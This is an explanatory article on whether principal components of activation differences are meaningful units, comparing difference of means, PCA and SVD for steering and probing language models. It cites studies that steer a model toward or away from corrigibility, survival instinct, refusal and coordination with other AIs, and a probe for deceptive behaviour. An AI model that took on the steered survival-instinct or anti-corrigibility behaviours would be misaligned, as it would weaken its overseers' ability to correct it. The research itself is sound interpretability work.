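# Are principal components of activation differences meaningful units of model behavior?

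## Activation differences and the question of units

An activation difference is the result of subtracting one of a language model's internal states from another. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use these differences to look for the internal cause of a behavior. For example, they run a model on requests that it refuses and on requests that it answers, then subtract to get a list of numbers that should be related to refusal. Usually they collect many differences and summarize them as an average or as a few principal components, the directions along which the differences vary most. People then give the summary a name, such as "the refusal direction", and start to talk about it as a part of the model. Whether it is one depends on which of at least four meanings of "part" they have in mind.

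### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running vector and adds its output back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and in a typical model it holds thousands of numbers per token.

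Suppose activations had only three entries, and the activation was (4, 1, 5) at the end of a harmful request and (3, 1, 3) at the end of a harmless one. The activation difference is (1, 0, 2). A second pair of requests might give (2, 0, 4), which is twice as long but has the same direction, since a direction is a vector considered without its length. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine similarity of (1, 0, 2) is 1 with (2, 0, 4), about 0.75 with (1, 2, 2), and 0 with (2, 0, −1), which is at right angles to it.

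A subspace is the set of all vectors you can build by combining given directions. For example, combining (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −1) in all proportions produces every vector whose middle entry is zero, which is a plane in three-dimensional space. Other pairs at right angles produce the same plane, such as (3, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 3), or (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Much of the argument over principal components arises because a subspace does not determine which directions to use as its axes.

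### Concepts as directions

The hope that subtracting activations can isolate a concept rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model processing a text to setting sliders along thousands of directions, one for each thing the model detects. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's popularity to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

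The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false. Several language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support and is hard to refute, but Lee and colleagues object that it barely counts as a hypothesis until someone specifies the model, layer, dataset and exact concept. Their best example is a small model of the board game Othello, on which researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate. Both distinctions describe the same board, but only the second matched a direction in the model.

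Another problem is that a space of a thousand dimensions holds at most a thousand directions at right angles to each other, while a language model presumably represents more than a thousand concepts. Superposition is the proposal that networks get around this limit by letting directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two concepts stored in a single number. The first concept adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number means the first and a negative number means the second. The scheme fails only when both occur together and cancel, which happens in one text out of ten thousand if each occurs independently in one out of a hundred. But the decoder has to treat positive and negative values separately, because a purely linear reading recovers at most half of the variance of either concept, however rare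 the two are. With superposition, an activation difference along one concept's direction also shifts the reading for every concept whose direction overlaps with it.

In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to dispute openly how much superposition real models contain. The main evidence for superposition had been that neurons, the individual computing units inside a layer, often respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues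 (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also defend neurons as units, but acknowledge that how many meanings a neuron has can depend on what counts as a single concept.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), counts how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. The count is about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest. These counts matter here even if Cammarata is right, because all those neurons add their outputs to one residual stream a few thousand numbers wide, where their contributions have to overlap however tidy each neuron is by itself. Most researchers take their differences in the residual stream.

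### Three different subtractions

The most common activation difference compares two prompts in one model. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, subtract the activation on a negative prompt from the activation on its positive counterpart (a truthful prompt, for example) and combine the results over many pairs. Only the text changes, so the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two texts. Nguyen and Leng note that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. The usual remedy is a large contrast set, two groups of prompts that ideally differ in only one behavior. Averaging over many pairs reduces the unwanted differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that run through the whole set. If all the harmful requests are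 longer than the harmless ones, the direction will also reflect length.

A second line of work keeps the text fixed and changes the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after finetuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset. The method subtracts the original model's activation from the finetuned model's activation at the same token of the same text, then averages the differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the finetuning data. The average still revealed what the finetuning had taught. One model had acquired a love of cats from finetuning on number sequences. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and requested a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something about a "cozy cat coffee". The researchers suspect overfitting, since mixing unrelated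 text into the training data mostly removed the effect. A large, readable difference can therefore result as much from narrow training data as from the behavior that the training instilled.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare activations before and after safety training. They fit a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and study the main directions of the change. They point out that any such comparison may miss the model's ability to recognize toxic content if it had that ability before safety training. Subtracting activations on contrasting prompts would pick it up. The two methods can therefore give different directions as important for safety without either being wrong.

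The third subtraction starts from averages over many conditions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the responses in each role. They then subtracted the mean of all the role averages and computed principal components of the differences. The baseline is thus the mean of the chosen roles, rather than a prompt or an older model, and adding many similar roles would shift it. Lu and colleagues also computed a simpler contrast, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the roles. They recommend this contrast over the first principal component for work on other models, because another model's first component may not relate to the Assistant.

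All three procedures return a vector with the same number of entries, and researchers can run the same software on any of these vectors. This makes it easy to apply a finding about one kind of vector to another, even though it may not hold there.

### Four senses of "meaningful unit"

A direction is *predictive* if we can forecast the behavior from an activation's position along it. It is *causal* if changing activations along it changes the behavior. It is *reproducible* if it reappears with other data and other methods. It is *unique* if it belongs to the only correct way of dividing the behavior into parts.

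Researchers use probes to test prediction. To test causation, they use steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation, which removes each activation's component along the direction. They can also find competing candidate units for the same behavior with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a longer scale of six levels, from "the information is there" to a faithful account of the mechanism, and caution that meeting one level does not always imply meeting another.

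A signal can predict a behavior without causing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe that separates truthful from deceptive behavior into parts, then intervened on them. Intervening on some parts changed both the probe's output and the model's behavior, while intervening on others changed only the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues more generally that a readable signal may be a by-product that doesn't influence the model's behavior.

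Part of the reason is statistical. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the weights of a good probe and the difference between two group averages are different objects. Suppose two groups differ by 1 on average in each of two independent entries, and the second entry has a hundred times the variance of the first. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the best linear probe has weights in the proportion 1 to 0.01 because the second entry is much noisier. Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, even though both are computed correctly from the same data. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that a probe and a displacement belong to different mathematical spaces, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other unless we specify how to translate between them.

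Uniqueness is a much stronger claim than the other three, and the small example from earlier shows why steering cannot establish it. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse equals the sum of the first and third entries of its activation. Adding (1, 0, 2) raises the tendency by 3, and adding the perpendicular vector (2, 0, −1) raises it by 1. The alternative axes (3, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 3) raise it by 4 and 2. Any vector whose first and third entries sum to more than zero will raise it, and half of all vectors meet that condition.

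In real models, many different vectors can induce the same behavior. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) recounts that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all did so. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used seven styles of prompt to make steering vectors for 36 behavior datasets. Vectors from different styles pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well.

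Predictive accuracy doesn't identify a unique direction either. Pan and colleagues searched the first 100 components of the change at each layer for the one that best predicted refusal. The best ones were nearly as accurate as a standard probe direction, and all of them had almost no cosine similarity with it. Picking the best of 100 components favors lucky results, but luck probably doesn't explain this one, because the same search among components of the trained model's ordinary activations failed. Several perpendicular directions therefore carried information about refusal at once.

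Reproducibility looks more promising, since an artifact ought to vanish when the data change, but it doesn't settle the question. Lu and colleagues have good evidence of reproducibility. The positions of roles along the first component correlate above 0.92 between each pair of their three models, and a rerun with 240 character traits in place of roles gave a similar leading component. Yet their Assistant contrast worked as well as that component in their interventions, and they report only that the cosine similarity between the two exceeds 0.71 at the middle layer, so the two could be nearly 45 degrees apart. With two stable, effective directions, neither is unique. Principal component analysis also always picks the direction in which the data vary most, so it will find the same component whenever the data have the same shape, whether or not the model computes anything along it.

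Moving from the first three senses to the fourth requires an assumption about how the model produces the behavior. In the toy example, suppose harmfulness moved only the first entry, the topic of the request moved only the third, and some later layer read the first entry by itself. Then there would be a reason to call (1, 0, 0) a unit in the fourth sense that would not apply to (1, 0, 2). Many applications don't need this assumption. A monitor that flags likely refusals needs only a predictive direction, and shifting a model's tone needs only a causal one. But a statement such as "refusal consists of a main component and a role-playing component" does need it, because the statement lists parts, and a different choice of axes for the same plane would give a different list.

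## How means, PCA and SVD turn differences into directions

The directions found depend first on the calculation used. Two standard calculations can return perpendicular directions from the same activation differences, and papers sometimes use one name for both. Most of the disagreement comes from whether the calculation subtracts the average difference before analyzing the rest.

### The average difference

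Suppose a researcher has n pairs of prompts, and the first member of each pair shows some behavior while the second doesn't. Write pᵢ and qᵢ for the model's activations on the two members of pair i, and dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ for the activation difference. The difference of means is

μ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Averaging the positives and negatives separately and then subtracting gives the same vector, so the method also works on two unpaired sets of prompts. *Selective Steering* (2026) uses this form, then divides μ by its length to keep only the direction. It describes the method as the most established way to build a steering vector.

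Since μ depends only on two averages, shuffling which positive goes with which negative doesn't change it, but the methods below do depend on the pairing. If both members of a pair are about cooking, subtraction cancels much of what cooking contributes to the activations. After a shuffle, one member might be about cooking and the other about tax law, so the differences would vary with topic as well as behavior.

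*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen et al., 2023) subtracts the overall average activation from the average of a target set. This gives another difference of means, with a different baseline. Despite the name, it isn't the centering done before PCA.

### What centering removes

PCA on paired differences has three steps. First, subtract μ from every dᵢ. Second, compute the covariance matrix

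C = average of (dᵢ − μ)(dᵢ − μ)ᵀ

where the product of a vector with its own transpose (marked ᵀ) is an outer product, a square table containing every entry multiplied by every other entry. Third, find the direction along which the centered differences have the greatest variance, which is the top eigenvector of C.

The uncentered version skips the first step. It stacks the differences as the rows of a table and runs an SVD on it directly. The first right singular vector is the direction v, of length 1, that maximizes the average of (v·dᵢ)², where v·dᵢ is the sum of entry-by-entry products. It is also the top eigenvector of the second moment

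M = average of dᵢdᵢᵀ

Software for PCA often runs an SVD internally, so you can't tell whether someone centered the data just from knowing that they "used SVD". In the Python library scikit-learn, the PCA class centers the data before its SVD and the TruncatedSVD class doesn't, according to the *PCA* documentation.

One identity connects C, M and μ. Multiply out the product inside C:

(dᵢ − μ)(dᵢ − μ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ − dᵢμᵀ − μdᵢᵀ + μμᵀ

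Now average over the pairs. The first term becomes M. The two middle terms each become −μμᵀ, because the average of dᵢ is μ, and the last term is μμᵀ already. So C = M − μμᵀ, or

M = C + μμᵀ

For a single direction v, the average squared size of the differences along v therefore equals their variance along v plus (v·μ)². Uncentered SVD ranks directions by the sum of both terms, while centered PCA uses only the variance and so ignores the difference of means. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, which is about the clearest possible evidence for a direction, C is zero and centered PCA can't identify that direction.

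Statisticians center data to remove the mean level, which is a nuisance in most datasets. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) explains that without centering, the first component of its data would mostly reflect the mean level rather than variation around it. With activation differences, however, the mean is usually what the researcher built the contrast set to measure.

### Restoring the mean with signs

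*Representation Engineering* (2023) popularized PCA on activation differences. To find a direction for a function such as honesty, the method runs the model on the same instructions and responses under two prompts, one that calls for the function and one that doesn't, and records the activation at each token of the response. It subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies every second difference by −1, and runs PCA on the results. The first component is the "reading vector", and its dot product with an activation from new text gives the score.

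Randomly flipping the signs of the differences keeps centering from removing their mean. We multiply each dᵢ by a random sign sᵢ, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The outer product of sᵢdᵢ with itself is still dᵢdᵢᵀ, because sᵢ² = 1, so the second moment M is unchanged. But the average of the flipped differences is now close to zero, so centering subtracts little. In expectation, the covariance of the flipped differences is (1 − 1/n)M, or 0.99M with 100 pairs, which has the same top eigenvector as M.

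*Representation Engineering* alternates the signs instead of drawing them at random. This works equally well if the order of the pairs is unrelated to their content. If odd-numbered pairs came from one template and even-numbered pairs from another, the flipped differences would average to half the gap between the two templates' mean differences, and centering would subtract that average.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two PCA variants with confusing names. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. These average to zero and have second moment M/4, so PCA gives the same direction as uncentered SVD of the differences, which keeps the contribution of their mean, μ. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the raw differences, and ordinary centering then removes μ.

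### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two entries and the first represents the concept. Four pairs of prompts give the differences (1.32, 0.71), (1.32, −0.71), (0.68, 0.71) and (0.68, −0.71). Their average is (1, 0), and their variance is about 0.1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The second axis might reflect sentence length or anything else that differs within pairs but averages out across them.

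The second moment is 1² + 0.1 = 1.1 along the first axis and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 along the second, so uncentered SVD returns (1, 0), the concept. Centered PCA removes the mean, which leaves variances of 0.1 and 0.5, so it returns the perpendicular direction (0, 1). If every 0.71 is replaced with 2, the variance along the second axis rises to 4, which exceeds 1.1, and uncentered SVD also returns (0, 1). Keeping the mean therefore doesn't recover the concept when the unwanted variance is larger than the second moment along the concept's axis.

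| Method | Variances 0.1 and 0.5 | Variances 0.1 and 4 | Variances 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Uncentered SVD | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| PCA with random signs, many pairs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Centered PCA | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The last column shows that centered PCA succeeds only when the strength of the concept varies between pairs more than anything else does. This can happen in practice. If an instruction to sound happy has a large effect on some sentences and hardly any on others, the differences will be spread out along the happiness direction even after centering.

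Real data will rarely line up with the axes like this. Suppose the average difference is (1, 1) and the variances are 0.1 and 4. Uncentered SVD then returns roughly (1, 4.1), which lies between the average and the high-variance axis and has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the average. Centered PCA still returns (0, 1), whose cosine similarity to the average is 0.71. A centered component can therefore be similar to the difference of means, and steer in the expected direction, even though PCA subtracted the mean before finding the component.

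PCA also doesn't determine the sign of a component, since v and −v describe the same axis. *EasySteer* chooses the sign that gives the positive activations the higher average projection. The two averages differ by v·μ, where μ is the difference of means. If v is perpendicular to μ, this difference is zero and noise determines the sign.

Researchers interpret the components that remain after centering quite differently. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steers with the leading components. It aligns their signs, combines them with weights based on the variance each explains, and rescales the result to the length of the difference of means. If it used only the first component in the first column of the table, the resulting vector would be the same length as the average difference but perpendicular to it. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*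 (2026), which aims to steer emotion, instead treats the leading components of its centered differences as variation between tasks and projects them out. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) writes each of its local steering vectors as the mean plus a weighted sum of components.

Whether principal components overlap with mean differences depends on what varies in each dataset, so algebra alone can't settle it. There is some evidence that they overlap. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) computed a first component from differences at one position in the text and removed it from mean vectors computed elsewhere. This lowered the steering success rate of vectors averaged over the prompt and the answer by 8–22 percentage points, depending on the model. The drop indicates overlap, because removing a component perpendicular to a vector leaves the vector unchanged.

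### Decomposing a fitted change

Centering also happens, less visibly, when researchers compare two versions of a model by fitting a map between them, as Pan and colleagues did for safety training. Let x be an activation in the old model and y the activation in the new model on the same text. The first step is to find the matrix W and the vector b for which Wx + b comes closest to y, in average squared distance. The second is to subtract the identity matrix I, which stands for no change, so that the predicted change is (W − I)x + b. The third is to run an SVD on W − I, which splits it into a sum:

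W − I = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term computes v·x, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along u. The map therefore reads from the input along the right singular vector v and writes to the output along the left singular vector u. Pan and colleagues analyze the right singular vectors.

These can be very different. Suppose training changes the model so that it adds twice the first entry of every activation to the second. The activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 7), and (1, 0) becomes (1, 2). All the changes are along (0, 1), but the right singular vector is (1, 0). It identifies what triggers the change, and one would need the left vector to learn what the change is. (In the SVD of stacked differences this issue doesn't arise, because there the left singular vectors index the pairs and only the right ones are directions in activation space.)

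The SVD is applied to W − I, so it leaves out the vector b. If training added (0, 5) to every activation, the fit would give W = I and b = (0, 5). W − I would then be zero, and a researcher would find nothing to decompose even if the added vector made the model refuse every request. In general, W depends only on how x and y vary around their averages, so fitting b has much the same effect as centering. The best-fitting b equals μ − (W − I)x̄, where μ is the average change and x̄ is the average old activation.

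The singular values measure how strongly the map responds to each input direction, not how much that direction contributes to the changes in the data. Suppose the map doubles the size of its input along one direction, where activations have a variance of 0.01, and preserves the size of its input along another, where the variance is 1. The singular values are 2 and 1, so the first direction ranks higher, but it contributes only 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to the variance of the changes, while the second contributes 1. An effective rank computed from these singular values therefore describes the fitted matrix. It would equal the effective rank of the changes in the data only under special conditions, such as when activations vary equally in every direction.

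### Comparisons of the methods

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the difference of means with PCA and with classifier weights, both in theory and in a language model. In the theoretical part, they looked for the single vector v that, added to every negative activation qᵢ, brings it closest to its positive partner pᵢ, as measured by the average of |pᵢ − qᵢ − v|². The derivative of this error with respect to v is 2(v − μ), where μ is the difference of means. The derivative is zero only at v = μ, and the error is convex, so the difference of means is the best choice.

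This holds for any dataset, because the average always minimizes squared error. But squared error measures distance in activation space and weights all directions equally, while a model's behavior may depend on only some of them. So μ may not be the best vector for changing what the model does.

Im and Li also consider the ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector v*. The difference of means recovers v* exactly. PCA on the activations themselves returns the direction in which they vary most, which needn't be related to v*. A logistic classifier that starts from zero weights points along μ after its first training step, but later steps can move it away. Im and Li correctly note that PCA on the differences has no defined component, because the differences have no variance. However, they attribute this method to *Representation Engineering* and leave out the alternating signs.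 With the signs, the inputs would be v* and −v*, and PCA would return v*. If their code follows their formula, their results for this method are evidence about centered PCA, not the original procedure.

The researchers steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the answer showing the behavior, first after adding the vector and then after subtracting it. A good vector should make the first number high and the second low. "One-boxing" is a choice in a decision-theory puzzle.

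| Behavior | Difference of means | PCA on differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69 / 14 | 47 / 24 | 42 / 21 |
| Corrigibility | 86 / 24 | 64 / 51 | 79 / 37 |
| One-boxing | 65 / 32 | 51 / 41 | 54 / 37 |
| Refusal | 88 / 23 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 49 |
| Self-awareness | 65 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 40 / 18 |
| Survival instinct | 62 / 22 | 55 / 34 | 43 / 34 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 / 28 | 54 / 44 | 56 / 36 |

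The difference of means performed better than the PCA vector in every comparison, in both directions. On refusal and self-awareness, reversing the PCA vector made almost no difference, as expected if it is nearly perpendicular to the behavior. A plot of the corrigibility data supports this explanation. The positive and negative activations differ mainly in a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, as in the first column of the worked example.

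The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the vectors differed in length as well as direction. Im and Li left the difference of means at its natural length but scaled the PCA vectors to length 1. They then chose a multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3, so no PCA vector was longer than 3. They do raise this problem for the classifier, whose vector on corrigibility had a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter.

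The mean's advantage was also smaller outside multiple choice. When the model wrote free-form answers and GPT-4 scored them, the difference of means produced the largest change on four behaviors and the classifier on the other three. On corrigibility, the classifier changed the score by 7.6 points and the mean by 2.3. On questions where the model was already inclined to give the desired answer, the mean lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by 44 points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct, while the classifier raised it slightly in every case. The theorem doesn't cover these questions, since it concerns only moving negative activations toward positive ones.

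PCA does better in other comparisons. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested directions in Llama-2-7b-chat on pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant situation. PCA on differences agreed closely with the difference of means. These were also the only two simple methods that did well on a removal test, which projects out the direction and then trains a new classifier to see whether it can still recover the concept. PCA probably did well because the more pleasant sentence comes first in some pairs and second in others, so subtracting them in the order given produces the mix of signs that centered PCA needs.

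PCA's results are mixed when it is used to detect a concept rather than to steer. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested the PCA method from *Representation Engineering* on hallucination detection in Llama-3.1-8B. On one benchmark it was 77% accurate, against 92% for linear regression and 93% for logistic regression at their best single layers, and it also trailed both on a second benchmark. But when they applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, PCA reached 80%, against 79% for linear regression and 71% for logistic regression. A direction fitted without labels may be less likely to pick up quirks of its training set, but one transfer test is weak evidence for that.

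### Two faults in repeng

The effects of centering can be hard to notice because the software returns a vector of the right shape whatever happens. *repeng* (Vogel, 2024) is a Python library that makes steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, and some of its code comes from the *Representation Engineering* repository. *Two bugs in repeng* describes an attempt to build a vector for a single concept. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", and the negative prompt varied over a list of baseline words.

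With a fixed positive activation p, each difference is p − qᵢ, and the average difference is p − q̄, where q̄ is the average negative activation. Subtracting this average from each difference gives q̄ − qᵢ. The p cancels, so the positive prompt about oceans cannot affect the resulting direction. Consistent with this, the library's direction had a cosine similarity of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone at every layer.

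The author also measured how well directions from two halves of the data agreed. The similarity was about 0.1–0.4 for the library's PCA and about 0.98 for the difference of means. This check would have exposed the problem even without the algebra. The author limits the claim to contrasts with a constant positive prompt. When the positive prompts also vary, centering still removes the average difference, but the remaining variation can include differences in the concept's strength, which PCA may then find.

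The second fault is that running the same code twice on the same data gave different vectors. The library calls scikit-learn's PCA with default settings, which can select a randomized algorithm for large tables. This algorithm approximates the leading singular vectors starting from random numbers, and the library didn't fix the random seed. For strong concepts the result barely changed, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. At 0.52, the two vectors are almost 60 degrees apart.

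Switching to the exact solver fixes this, and the author submitted that change. The randomized algorithm is least reliable when the leading singular values are close together, because several directions then explain nearly the same amount of variation. In that case, an exact solver still returns the same direction every time for a given dataset, but adding or dropping a few prompts could change that direction substantially.

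## Orthogonality and rotation in theory

PCA has a unique solution, apart from signs, whenever the variances of its components are all different. This theorem about matrices does not imply that the components are the separate factors that produced the data. In general they are not, because PCA always returns perpendicular directions and the factors behind a model's behavior need not be perpendicular.

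### Two factors 60 degrees apart

Suppose two factors produce all the activation differences in a dataset, for example how harmful a request is and how much role-play it involves. The first factor moves activations along a = (0.87, 0.5) and the second along b = (0.87, −0.5). Both vectors have length 1, and they are 60 degrees apart. The strengths of the factors, s and t, vary independently from pair to pair, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each difference is then

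d = sa + tb = (0.87(s + t), 0.5(s − t))

The sum s + t and the difference s − t are uncorrelated, and each has variance 2. The variance of d is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 along the first axis and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 along the second, and the two axes are the principal components. The first component, (1, 0), accounts for 75% of the variance and lies 30 degrees from each factor. The second, (0, 1), lies 60 degrees from each factor, ignoring sign.

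So neither component is a single factor. The first measures the total amount of harm and role-play, and the second measures which of the two is stronger. A researcher who read the prompts that score highest on the first component would find harmful role-play requests and could give the component a sensible name. Adding this component to activations would increase both harm and role-play. Its cosine similarity to each factor would be 0.87, which looks like close agreement.

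More data doesn't help, because the estimate converges on (1, 0). Unequal strengths help a little. If s has variance 4 instead of 1, the first component moves to within 7 degrees of a. But the second has to be perpendicular to the first, so it ends up 37 degrees from b. This is one reason to be more suspicious of later components than of the first.

When two factors are equally strong, the principal components are the sum and difference of their directions, even if those directions are nearly perpendicular. For example, if two factors with variance 1 had directions 89 degrees apart, the components' variances would be 1.02 and 0.98, and the first component would lie 44.5 degrees from each factor. Factor directions in a real model may be nearly perpendicular, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude. Even then, the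 components roughly align with the factors only if the factors' variances clearly differ.

Under superposition, the factors can't all be exactly orthogonal. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations as sums of nearly orthogonal parts, and adds that concepts with strongly correlated strengths can create nonlinear structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), however, argues that vision models need orthogonal representations to handle new combinations of concepts. Even if language models also represent some concepts orthogonally, PCA would recover them only if their variances differed.

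### Rotation ambiguity

The 60-degree example is a case of a more general problem. Put the activation differences in the columns of a matrix X, the factor directions in the columns of A, and the factor strengths in the rows of S, so that X = AS. For any rotation matrix R, the product RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so we can insert it without changing anything:

X = AS = A(RRᵀ)S = (AR)(RᵀS)

The new directions AR, with the new strengths RᵀS, reproduce every difference exactly. If the old strengths were uncorrelated with variance 1, the new ones are too. For example, rotating the strengths above by 45 degrees gives (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. The matching directions are (a + b)/√2 = (1.22, 0) and (a − b)/√2 = (0, 0.71). These are the principal components, whose lengths are √1.5 and √0.5. The angle between the directions can change from 60 to 90 degrees because R rotates the strengths rather than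 the directions. Infinitely many descriptions fit equally well. PCA picks the one with perpendicular directions by convention, and the data provide no evidence for that choice.

If the strengths have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, no analysis of the same data can distinguish the original factors from rotated versions of them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) explains that rotating independent Gaussian factors doesn't change their distribution. Every rotation therefore makes the data equally likely.

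Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of students who take an exam with many questions. PCA might reduce their scores to two dimensions, and an analyst who rotates the axes might find that one looks like linguistic ability and the other like logical-mathematical ability. Statisticians objected that any other rotation fits equally well, which Anderson and Rubin proved for Gaussian factors in 1956. Analysts kept rotating the axes because the rotated ones were often easier to interpret.

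### Equal and nearly equal variances

When two components have equal variances, every direction in their plane has that same variance, so PCA's choice of axes there is arbitrary. When the variances are close but not equal, the true components are well defined, but a small error in the data can rotate the estimated ones far from them.

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that depends only on the gap between the true variances. As restated in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025), it says that for the subspace of the first d components

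sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1})

Here Θ is the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the error in the covariance matrix, measured in the direction where it is largest. The denominator is the gap between the variance of the last component included and that of the first one left out, so gaps between components inside the subspace don't matter.

Suppose the true variances are 1.02, 0.98 and 0.10, and the covariance error is 0.03. For the first component alone, the bound on the sine of the angle is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a sine can't exceed 1. For the plane of the first two components, the bound is 0.06/0.88 = 0.07, or about 4 degrees. An error of 0.03 in the covariance between the first two axes turns the first component by 28 degrees. If the error instead lowers the first variance to 0.99 and raises the second to 1.01,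 the two components swap places. The plane doesn't change in either case. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original theorem concerns subspaces to avoid trouble with repeated eigenvalues.

Errors of this size are normal. With roughly Gaussian data, a variance estimated from n pairs has a standard error of about √(2/n) times its value, which is 14% for 100 pairs and 2% for 5,000. A study could therefore have good evidence that some behavior varies within a ten-dimensional subspace but almost no evidence that the seventh component is a meaningful unit on its own.

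The obvious way to check whether components are stable is to draw the data again. *Structural Inference* (2025) does this for principal components of susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a small language model respond to slight changes in the data distribution. It repeats the analysis on 10 independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset and reports the mean and spread of each component's entries. Stability is a prerequisite for assigning meaning to the components, as the paper states, but it is not sufficient. In the 60-degree example, the variances of 1.5 and 0.5 are far enough apart that every large draw would give almost the same components, but those components would still not be the factors.

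### The choice of inner product

The ordinary meaning of "perpendicular", used so far, is also a choice. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and two vectors are perpendicular if that number is zero. The usual rule multiplies matching entries and adds the results, but other rules weight or mix the entries first.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that training doesn't pick out one of these rules. A language model computes a vector λ for the text so far and has a vector γ for each possible next token. The token's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). If we double the first entry of every token vector and halve the first entry of every text vector, all the products λ·γ stay the same, so the probabilities and the training loss do too. But the differences (1, 1) and (1,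 −1) between token vectors, which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. Multiplying the token vectors by any invertible matrix also leaves the probabilities unchanged, as long as the text vectors are multiplied by the inverse of its transpose.

We can also use this rescaling on the 60-degree factors. Dividing the first entry by √3 turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are perpendicular. But this also makes the variance 0.5 along both axes, so PCA no longer has a unique answer.

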